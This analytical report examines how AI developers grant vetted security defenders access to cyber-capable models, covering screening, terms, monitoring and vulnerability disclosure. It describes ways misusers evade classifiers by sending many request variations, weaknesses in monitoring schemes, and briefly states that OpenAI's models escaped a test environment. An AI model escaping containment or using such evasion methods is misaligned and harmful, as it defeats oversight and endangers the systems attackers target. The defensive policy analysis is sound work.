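When few applicants are malicious, even an accurate check will reject more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them are malicious, and the check rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. It would admit 2 malicious applicants and reject the other 18, but it would also reject 499 honest applicants, so only 3.5% of the people it rejected would be malicious.

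The table compares this procedure with others, also using invented rates. The stricter check catches 95% of malicious applicants but rejects 20% of honest ones. The appeal reinstates 90% of rejected honest applicants and 10% of rejected malicious ones.

| Illustrative procedure | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 0 |
| One check | 2 | 499 |
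| One stricter check | 1 | 1,996 |
| One check, with an appeal | about 4 | 50 |
| One check, and everyone rejected tries once more | about 4 | 25 |

The stricter check keeps out one more malicious applicant and turns away 1,497 more honest ones. It is worth using only if that one attacker would do more harm than the 1,497 defenders would prevent. This could be true for a model that breaks into well-protected networks by itself, but it is unlikely for a model that only answers more questions about malware. So it makes sense to check applicants more strictly for the more dangerous tiers, as both companies do.

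An appeal lets in about 450 honest people who were wrongly rejected, along with about two more malicious ones. Letting everyone try again has a similar effect in the table, but it becomes dangerous without a limit. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If attempts were independent, a malicious applicant who tried seven times would have a 52% chance of getting in, and about 10 of the 20 would succeed. Real attempts are not independent. A forged passport that failed once will probably fail again, but an attacker also learns from each refusal. A developer that allows repeated applications should compare each one with the applicant's earlier attempts.

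Stolen accounts may be a bigger problem than impostors. The single check admits 9,481 honest people. If attackers took over one in a thousand of their accounts in a year, they would gain about nine accounts, compared with the two they got by applying. In that case, better account security would prevent more misuse than a better identity check. This also applies to invited organisations, because attackers can steal their employees' accounts.

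Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into this example. A developer can estimate how many honest applicants it rejects by investigating a random sample of rejections. The number of impostors it admits is much harder to measure, because successful impostors look like any other users until they start misusing the model.

### Large banks and small ones

Banking shows how early access can favour large firms, whichever method the developer uses. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reported in April that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup had access to Mythos Preview. Of the five, Anthropic had publicly named only JPMorgan. All five were also on OpenAI's first list of participants.

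Some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, while others accepted the restriction. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access but that he thought it was right to limit it for now.

Small banks rarely write their own core software, so they could benefit from fixes that larger banks and vendors bring about. But Anthropic's contracts initially barred partners from sharing their findings outside the programme. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic dropped this restriction in May, around the time Representative Josh Gottheimer pressed it to do so. The community banks' association, ICBA (2026), had already approached Glasswing members in April on behalf of its own members.

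The American Banker opinion piece *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers* objected that roughly 50 organisations could not represent the financial system, since they left out community banks, credit unions and payment processors. The objection was fair in April and is still partly right. By June, Anthropic had invited at least one regional bank, as PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) reports, but a few more invitations do not reach thousands of small institutions. Sharing findings helps them more, as long as the findings concern software they use.

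### Hospitals, utilities and local governments

The June expansion brought healthcare, power and water organisations into Glasswing, but the 100-million-people estimate suggests that most of the new partners were large or supplied many others. A town's water utility can now apply to the Cyber Verification Program, whose lowest tier Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. The utility would still need someone who can use the model and act on the results, which may be harder than getting in.

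A small hospital or utility would have more trouble qualifying to run its own offensive tests. Anthropic expects an in-house team to show, among other things, a recognised security certificate, a cybersecurity section in its organisation's annual report, a year-old paid bug bounty programme or a security obligation that applies to its sector. Many small hospitals and utilities already hire outside testers, and in that case Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. With a further approval, the firm's staff can use Claude for clients, who receive finished results but don't use the model themselves. This is probably the most realistic way to reach organisations without a security team, though they must be able to pay the firm.

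Anthropic also offers help to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. According to Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026), it will provide up to $15 million in credits, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments. The article also lists weekly technical training and extra places for larger local bodies that support critical infrastructure. The training may matter as much as the credits. The scheme is small, since $15 million would cover only 150 awards of $100,000.

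### Volunteer maintainers

Some volunteers who maintain open-source software would be important recipients under any rule based on reach, because their code may run on millions of machines. But many have no employer, budget or security team. They can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI as individuals, and they also benefit without applying when somebody else scans their code. Anthropic set out to scan thousands of open-source projects itself, and OpenAI had reached more than 1,000 projects with free scanning by April.

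More scanning means more reports for the same volunteers to handle. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations alongside the $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* breaks this down as $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation. The Apache money supports the foundation's infrastructure, security and community operations, according to Rusackas in *Project Glasswing and the ASF*.

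The credits are worth 25 times as much as the donations, but they can only pay for use of the model. A donation can pay a person to check reports and write repairs. Since repair is the bottleneck, maintainers would probably gain more from a shift towards donations than from more credits.

OpenAI's $10 million grant programme for cyber defence also pays in credits. Its first recipients were four security firms (Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits), although their work includes open-source code that others depend on. Two other OpenAI schemes are closer to what maintainers need. One gives credits and access to a tool that proposes patches to selected maintainers of critical projects. In the other, Patch the Planet, OpenAI works with Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

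### Independent researchers

Verification helps independent researchers more than any other group, because a developer is unlikely to invite individuals it has never heard of. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days. But if an automated check makes a mistake, independent researchers have no employer to argue for them.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant describes passing the Persona identity check and still being refused. Support staff said they could not find out why. Anthropic's programme had verified the same person instantly, which shows that two developers can reach opposite conclusions about the same applicant. Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, reports in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that the ID check kept failing and starting over. Two complaints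 are too few to show how common such errors are, and OpenAI may have had reasons that it did not share.

Some identity checks fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a guide to a more general identity check, lists blurry or expired documents and photos that do not match the selfie. Anthropic asks applicants to make sure that the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying. This is a problem for researchers who work under a pseudonym, because their best evidence may be credits for past discoveries under that name rather than their legal one.

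### Competitors, and a seller that chooses

Early access can also give a company a commercial advantage. A software company that finds the flaws in its product first can advertise it as safer, and a security company can sell services that its rivals cannot match. When the security firm Cycode joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, it announced its "verified access". Any qualified rival could apply to the same programme, so this advantage is easier to justify than one that depends on an invitation.

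Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, argues that Project Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. She says that large companies were sharing technical information in a private group, which might lead them to align their conduct in the market. She also says they were getting a benefit that their competitors could not have. Smaller browser makers could not use Mythos to secure their browsers as Google could, and smaller security firms were not partners as CrowdStrike was. Singh adds that it was unclear how companies were judged to be critical, since Meta and Oracle were not among the named partners.

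The point about exclusion depends on who decided to exclude others. Section 1 covers agreements between parties, so a company that decides alone whom to supply usually faces less legal risk than a group that agrees to shut out its rivals. Singh describes a collective decision, but according to Anthropic's announcements, Anthropic extends access itself, and nothing in them gives partners a veto over new members. Anthropic also admitted Google, a direct competitor in AI, and had roughly quadrupled the number of participants by June. The point about information sharing became weaker in May, when Anthropic let partners share findings with outsiders. Until then, they could share them only with each other.

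Singh's proposed remedy, a business review letter from the US Department of Justice, is reasonable even if the programme is lawful. Companies can request a letter to learn how the department views a planned collaboration. The process could limit what information partners exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for. The department issued such letters on an expedited basis during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out.

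The company choosing the recipients also wants to sell to them, a conflict of interest that antitrust law does not address. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and Anthropic sells Mythos Preview through their cloud platforms. Free credits can turn a partner into a paying customer. According to ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, Mike Krieger of Anthropic told Reuters that the company considers both safety and business needs when it sets prices. OpenAI has a similar interest because individual applicants need a paid plan, though it says that buying one does not guarantee approval.

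There is no good evidence that either company favoured customers over more important defenders. The launch partners make some of the world's most widely used operating systems, browsers, chips and network equipment, so someone with no commercial interest would have chosen many of the same companies. It would be more revealing to compare two vendors whose code is equally widely used, only one of which is a large customer, and see which got access first.

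Early recipients can also keep their advantage after a programme opens up. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members to the highest tier of the Cyber Verification Program. New applicants for that tier, however, must show that they are authorised to test systemically important infrastructure and explain what they cannot do in the tier below. A developer that opens applications should eventually hold the original members to the same standard, although there is a practical case for not interrupting their work.

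### Remedies and who uses them

Published criteria let applicants prepare and let outsiders check whether a developer treats similar cases alike. Anthropic now publishes the most detailed criteria. It lists the evidence it wants from in-house teams, testing firms and government teams, and gives target times for most decisions, though it warns that meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval. OpenAI details the steps of individual verification but describes its grounds for approval only in broad terms. Publishing criteria also helps impostors prepare, so developers have reason to ask for evidence that takes a long time to fake, such as a record of credited discoveries.

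Appeals are the weakest part of OpenAI's process. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, although some applicants can try again. OpenAI has made mistakes, and after correcting a technical issue in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and asked their owners to apply again, without promising to restore access. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation of the checks would teach attackers how to pass, but a reviewer could look at the whole case and reverse the result without revealing how the checks work. Anthropic can look up a person's verification records when it reviews an identity appeal. For the programme as a whole, it tells rejected applicants to reapply, ideally with stronger evidence. Organisations that were not invited to join Glasswing had no decision to appeal.

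When a developer can supervise only a limited number of users, reserving places for small defenders would keep them from losing out to large ones. Anthropic's credits for state and local governments come closest to this, because larger governments and companies cannot use up the awards meant for smaller ones. Neither Glasswing nor Trusted Access for Cyber has announced a fixed share of places for small organisations.

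Letting outsiders choose recipients would reduce the conflict of interest most directly. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whom to admit, except that Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. Both rely on outsiders in smaller ways. Anthropic, for example, accepts accreditation from testing bodies as evidence and lets open-source foundations decide how to spend its donations. A developer could go further and let an association such as ICBA, or a hospital or water-industry body, nominate small members for a set number of places. The developer would still check each nominee's identity and security. The association would have its own favourites, but it would know far more than an AI company about which small organisations most need help.

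## Setting the terms of use

After admitting a user, a developer must still decide what that user may do with the model. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email a successful applicant received in September, summarizes the terms of one agreement. The approval covered a single account and only the uses the applicant had described. It lifted the default blocks on basic penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) but not those on ransomware. Anthropic would monitor the account and could narrow or revoke the approval.

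The email is only a summary. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, applicants see any further programme terms before joining, but the public does not. OpenAI publishes its contract addendum for Trusted Access for Cyber, so outsiders can judge that agreement more easily.

### What an agreement has to settle

**Permitted tasks.** A list of permitted tasks makes misuse easier to recognise, but security work is hard to predict, and a narrow list can stop an honest user halfway through an investigation. A list of forbidden tasks gives honest users more room but leaves more loopholes. Anthropic uses both, permitting named kinds of work in each tier of its programme and excluding extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose from every tier.

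By default, Anthropic's approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and bug bounty research that follows the bounty programme's rules. A firm needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme for serving clients without that approval. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model directly, which would in effect make those clients unvetted users. OpenAI is more permissive. TechRadar reports that approved security companies can build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and offer them to clients. This should give many more defenders access, but it makes OpenAI more dependent on its partners' checks.

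**Which staff.** Each extra user adds an account that could be stolen and a person who could misuse the model, but a low limit on users may exclude people who need the model during an emergency. Anthropic sets lower limits for its more dangerous tiers. In those tiers, a customer can add only members of the team named in its application, and every administrator counts towards the limit. A customer that goes over the limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it removes someone.

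**Security.** Strict log-in rules slow users down but protect against stolen accounts. API keys, the codes that let software use a model without a person logging in, are a particular weakness because anyone who copies a key can use it. In the console, Anthropic's lowest tier accepts only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will accept no keys at all.

An agreement should also cover what the model does when it works on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) strongly encourages customers to turn on a review of the model's riskier actions before they run, but does not require it. OpenAI has good reason to require the review for its most permissive models, since its models escaped a test environment in July.

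Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A criminal group could easily afford these prices, so the prices mainly affect which defenders can use the model.

**Sharing lessons.** A partner that shares what it learns helps others who run the same software, but it may expose flaws it has not yet fixed. Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that Glasswing partners themselves had asked for confidentiality terms because they feared attackers would target them. Anthropic relaxed those terms in May, and each partner now decides what to share, even with regulators or the public, as long as it follows responsible-disclosure norms. This seems the better default because a partner can still keep its own flaws secret.

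**Reporting misuse.** A customer that discovers a stolen account should have to tell the developer quickly, because the same attacker may be using other customers' accounts. Anthropic requires firms that serve clients to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the service. It has not published a deadline for reporting misuse.

An agreement must also settle who pays for misuse. Under OpenAI's addendum, a customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties from any use of the approved credentials that breaks the addendum, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this clause are exempt. The clause gives a large bank a strong reason to guard its accounts, but it could frighten off a small charity. It will also do little to deter an impostor whom OpenAI cannot find.

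**Suspension and appeal.** A developer needs to be able to suspend an account immediately if someone seems to be using it for an attack, but a mistaken suspension could leave a hospital without the model during a real attack. Anthropic can withdraw access for violations "in our sole discretion", and its general terms promise only the notice, "if any", that the programme's own terms specify. Approved users can contest individual blocks through a form, which is useful but doesn't let them appeal a loss of access. A fairer agreement would allow immediate suspension for suspected serious harm, but promise the user reasons and a human review within a fixed time.

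### Tiers of safeguards on one model

A developer can offer the same model at several levels of access by turning off a classifier for some customers, which doesn't require changing the model. To change refusals the model learned in training, the developer usually has to train another version.

OpenAI used both methods in the three levels of access it described in May. The default level was GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. The second, Trusted Access for Cyber, gave verified defenders fewer classifier refusals on tasks such as malware analysis and checking patches. The third, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was trained mainly to refuse less, for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI did not intend the preview of this version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

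OpenAI illustrated the levels of access with an already public vulnerability. The user wanted a working exploit to confirm that a fix was effective. By default, GPT-5.5 refused or offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected software. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to try it on. The user then asked the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack and tested it on the practice server.

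In this example, the user names a website but gives no evidence of permission to attack it. The most permissive level therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier checks of the user and on the user's promise to do only authorised work.

### Daybreak and the Cyber models

OpenAI began this line of models in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could analyse compiled software without its source code, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In June, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber after a preview. CyberMaterial reports that only about 30 partners could use the full version at first, and that it reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in a standard test, up from 81.8% for the preview.

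In August, OpenAI split access to its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer classifiers that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests and to be better at finding unknown flaws and combining exploits.

OpenAI measured how often each version would answer requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a log-in or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of these requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. The test left out routine work such as code review, so Blue could still be useful for defence.

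A more permissive model does not always perform better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI attributes this to the Cyber model's shorter reports. The result supports OpenAI's advice that most defenders should start with Blue.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November even more narrowly. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, and that the rest were to follow over the next few weeks. OpenAI's researchers had used it to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. After a jump this large, it makes sense to try the terms on a few customers first, even if the others have passed the same checks.

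Anthropic offers the same models in all three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program but varies the safeguards by tier. Defense Access is for everyday security work, Red Team Access is for teams that simulate attackers, and Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. None of the tiers relaxes the safeguards on biology. The table compares these terms with OpenAI's. "Not announced" means OpenAI's August announcement doesn't include that term.

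| Term | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's terms for Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra in early testing. Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber, with GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 in every tier |
| Permitted tasks | Blue: finding flaws, malware analysis, incident response. Red: exploit validation and security testing | Defense: incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws. Red Team: penetration tests and exploit development. Specialized: testing critical infrastructure |
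| Whose systems | Authorised work only; approved partners may serve clients | Own systems by default; separate approval for clients |
| Staff limit | Not announced | Defense: none by default. Red Team: 75. Specialized: 25 |
| Data retention | Not announced | 30 days by default, with temporary exemptions |
| Log-in security | Hardware keys for individual accounts | Multi-factor log-in, with stricter rules in higher tiers |
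| Price | Not announced | $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2 |
| Sharing lessons | Not announced | Allowed for Glasswing partners; other members' terms not public |
| Reporting misuse | Not announced | Not public |
| Liability for misuse | Customer covers third-party claims, without the usual limit | Not public |
| Suspension and appeal | Not announced | Withdrawal at Anthropic's discretion after a violation; appeal terms not public |

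### Monitoring and confidentiality

A security team's prompts and the model's answers may contain the organisation's code, flaws in that code and working exploits. A developer that stores them therefore holds ways into its customers' systems, many of which rely on flaws that haven't been fixed. An intruder or a dishonest employee with access to these records could use them to break into those systems.

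Developers also have a good reason to keep these records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A developer could catch this attack by counting blocked requests without storing their text. But a count would miss an espionage campaign split into harmless-looking tasks across several accounts. To detect that, a system has to compare the contents of many requests.

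The conflict is sharpest for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. Many banks and other regulated companies rely on it. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its verification programme, said these customers were not eligible. By July they could join, but according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, they had to allow data retention in the part of their account they used for the programme. The restriction also affected other companies' products. The coding tool Cursor had to switch off its privacy mode for requests to these models, according to its *Cyber Safeguards*.

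Since June, Anthropic has also kept prompts to and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, even for customers it had promised zero retention. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic keeps data longer than 30 days only if a system has flagged it or the law requires it. These are reasonable protections against curious employees, but the flagged records that Anthropic keeps longer may well contain the most dangerous exploits.

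Both companies then looked for ways to monitor use without reading customers' data. OpenAI previewed its design, Private Safety Processing, in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the customer either stores the records itself or holds the encryption keys while OpenAI stores them. Automated systems search the records for patterns and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share evidence to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not yet check the privacy claim, because OpenAI had not published the technical details.

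Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, describes a similar system that sends its alerts directly to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer's own security staff must then handle the alerts. A large bank can do this, and may do it better than Anthropic because it knows which tests it has authorised, but a small utility may have nobody to read them.

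The arrangement works well against a thief who has stolen an employee's log-in, but badly if the customer is a front company or if the person misusing the model also handles the alerts. OpenAI's design is better in these cases because OpenAI receives its own signal. However, a category and a severity rating are weak evidence for suspending anyone, because a legitimate penetration test could produce the same rating as a real attack.

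Data retention remains the default, but Anthropic lets some customers keep zero retention until its new system is available. Only organisations with an exemption can use the Cyber Verification Program without retention, for internal work. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* makes this sound more general than it is. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a similar exemption for the Fable models as temporary and says Anthropic may withdraw it. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives under that exemption.

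For large organisations, the best compromise is probably for the customer to keep the records, as long as the developer is alerted to serious cases. The agreement could require the customer to show the relevant records to an independent reviewer both sides accepted in advance. That would let the developer investigate a suspicious customer without collecting details of every customer's flaws. Small organisations without staff to handle alerts may be safer if the developer keeps the records for a short time and watches for stolen accounts.

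Neither design does much to protect the owners of software that independent researchers examine. A bug bounty hunter's prompts may describe flaws in another company's product, and that company has no say in how long the AI developer keeps the prompts.

### Judging whether the terms can be enforced

A reader can test an agreement by asking what would happen if a user ignored each term. The developer's own systems enforce some terms whether or not the user cooperates, including which model and safeguards an account gets, how many people can use it, how they log in and when their access ends. Classifiers also enforce bans on particular tasks, but only when they recognise a forbidden request. It is also worth checking that these controls work when customers reach the model through a cloud company or a partner's product.

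Other terms can be enforced only through the contract, because a developer usually cannot see whether a customer had permission to test a system, checked its employees' backgrounds or reported a stolen account on time. The developer can punish a violation only after finding out about it, so these terms have little effect without records or audits. They also work better on a bank with a reputation and money to lose than on a company founded last year.

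Nobody can reliably enforce a rule about what happens to an exploit once a user has copied it. Suspending the user's account blocks new requests but doesn't get the exploit back, and the developer may never learn that the user shared it. If a single leaked exploit of a certain kind could cause a disaster, the developer should prevent the model from writing that kind of exploit for users in that tier, because a stricter contract clause would add almost no protection.

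## Handling the vulnerabilities that early users find

One of the most serious flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site could look genuine. wolfSSL's developers had fixed it by the time Anthropic described it in May, but most of the flaws Anthropic's models have found in open-source software have not yet been fixed.

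### From discovery to an installed fix

A finding starts as a candidate, a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. When Anthropic scans open-source projects itself, it sends many candidates to six outside security firms. The firm assigned to a candidate reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a private report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers then have to understand the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release a new version.

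A fix to a library like wolfSSL protects a router only after the company that makes the router has added the new version to its product, tested it and sent out an update, and the owner has installed that update. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, now considers it reasonable to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the fix comes out.

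In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average excludes flaws still unpatched at the time, which probably take longer to fix. It also excludes the wait before someone checks whether a suspected flaw is real and the time users take to install the update.

### How many flaws reached each stage

By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. A few partners gave their own results. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. But Anthropic's stage-by-stage figures cover only its own scans of open-source projects, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws partners found have been verified or fixed.

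Anthropic (2026) publishes the open-source figures on a dashboard. In the earlier column, the totals for reports and fixes come from a May message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), with totals copied from the dashboard, and the other figures come from Anthropic's May update.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
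| Confirmed as real | 1,587 of those | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Throughout that period, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, while maintainers fixed roughly 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that remain, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong, some describe flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release unannounced.

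Companies fixed their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies did not have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure.

Outsiders have questioned the figures. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic then left its public ledger of findings unchanged until late August. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixed flaws in the updated ledger but 421 on the dashboard. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones in the ledger,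 and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings it had checked were real.

The mismatch is a fair criticism, but the withdrawn entries are weak evidence of false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that editing a finding's details also creates a withdrawn entry, because the edited version gets a new hash. However, Anthropic did discover in November that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings, and it lowered three of its totals. Its rate of confirmed findings also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers will not fix, so the number of fixes better measures how much safer the software has become.

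### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Claude rates the severity of each finding first. An outside firm then rates the findings it reviews, and a maintainer may add another rating, usually when publishing a security advisory. Claude's ratings tend to be higher than theirs. By May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 1,094 (62%). Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

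Some maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best how people use their code. The outside firms have less reason to play flaws down, and they also rated them lower than Claude did. If Glasswing partners relied on Claude's ratings, and those were inflated to the same degree, about 6,000 of the 10,000 flaws would still be high or critical.

Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about a flaw's severity. This will matter more from January, when flaws that are more severe will get shorter deadlines. Silvanovich argues against using severity to set deadlines, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is true, but the expected harm depends on both, so maintainers who cannot fix everything should still start with the most severe flaws.

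### Shorter deadlines for publication

Coordinated disclosure needs a deadline because a software maker might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for years while its customers know nothing about it. The usual deadline has been 90 days. Many researchers also wait after a fix comes out before they publish the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Project Zero used to wait 30 days, and Anthropic waits about 45.

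In November, both organisations shortened their timetables. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, with few exceptions, whether or not the maker has fixed them. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, for reports made from 1 January 2027.

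Both organisations' main reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 2% chance each month of independently finding a given flaw. The chance over 90 days is then about 6%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over 90 days rises to about 49%, compared with 20% over 30 days.

But if the maker has no fix ready after 30 days, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker. Suppose all makers would meet a 90-day deadline, but only some would meet a 30-day one. At the old rediscovery rate of 2% a month, attackers learn of fewer unfixed flaws under the 30-day deadline only if at least 96% of makers meet it. At the 20% rate, 64% is enough. Faster rediscovery therefore greatly strengthens the case for short deadlines, but only for makers that can usually meet them. Large software companies may be able to, but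 many volunteer projects probably cannot, given how few of Anthropic's reports have led to fixes.

The software makers that Project Zero consulted had similar worries. They warned that cutting the deadline immediately would expose flaws while they were still learning to fix them quickly. A strict deadline could also push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others, or to stop trying to meet the deadline. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change. It kept few exceptions, partly because it now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and has little time to negotiate over each one.

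Anthropic's rules leave more room for negotiation. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. From January, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. Project Zero considers such a wait pointless, because attackers can quickly work out the details from the fix. The wait may still slow down less capable attackers, and it does little harm to other defenders as long as they know there is a fix to install.

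Anthropic has not kept to its own 90-day deadline for publishing flaws. In November, it acknowledged that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, and it gave them another 30 days. This was probably safer for users than publishing many unfixed flaws at once, but a deadline that often slips puts less pressure on software makers to fix flaws.

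A flaw may not stay secret even when nobody leaks the details. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before a public patch was available. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, people who know about an unfixed one should not even reveal which program it is in. Anthropic follows this rule in its ledger, withholding a project's name until the disclosure period ends.

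### What more reports mean for maintainers

Volunteer maintainers were already dealing with many worthless AI-written reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how this also drives away good researchers. One researcher who had contributed to some bug bounty programmes for a decade could no longer see himself sending them original research, because they did not distinguish him from people with no credibility.

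Anthropic's reports are much better than that. If the findings it sends without an outside check were as reliable as the ones the firms reviewed, about 190 of the 3,225 would be false alarms. But the roughly 3,000 real flaws would still need fixing. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Others asked for unchecked findings, which suits projects with their own people to sort through them.

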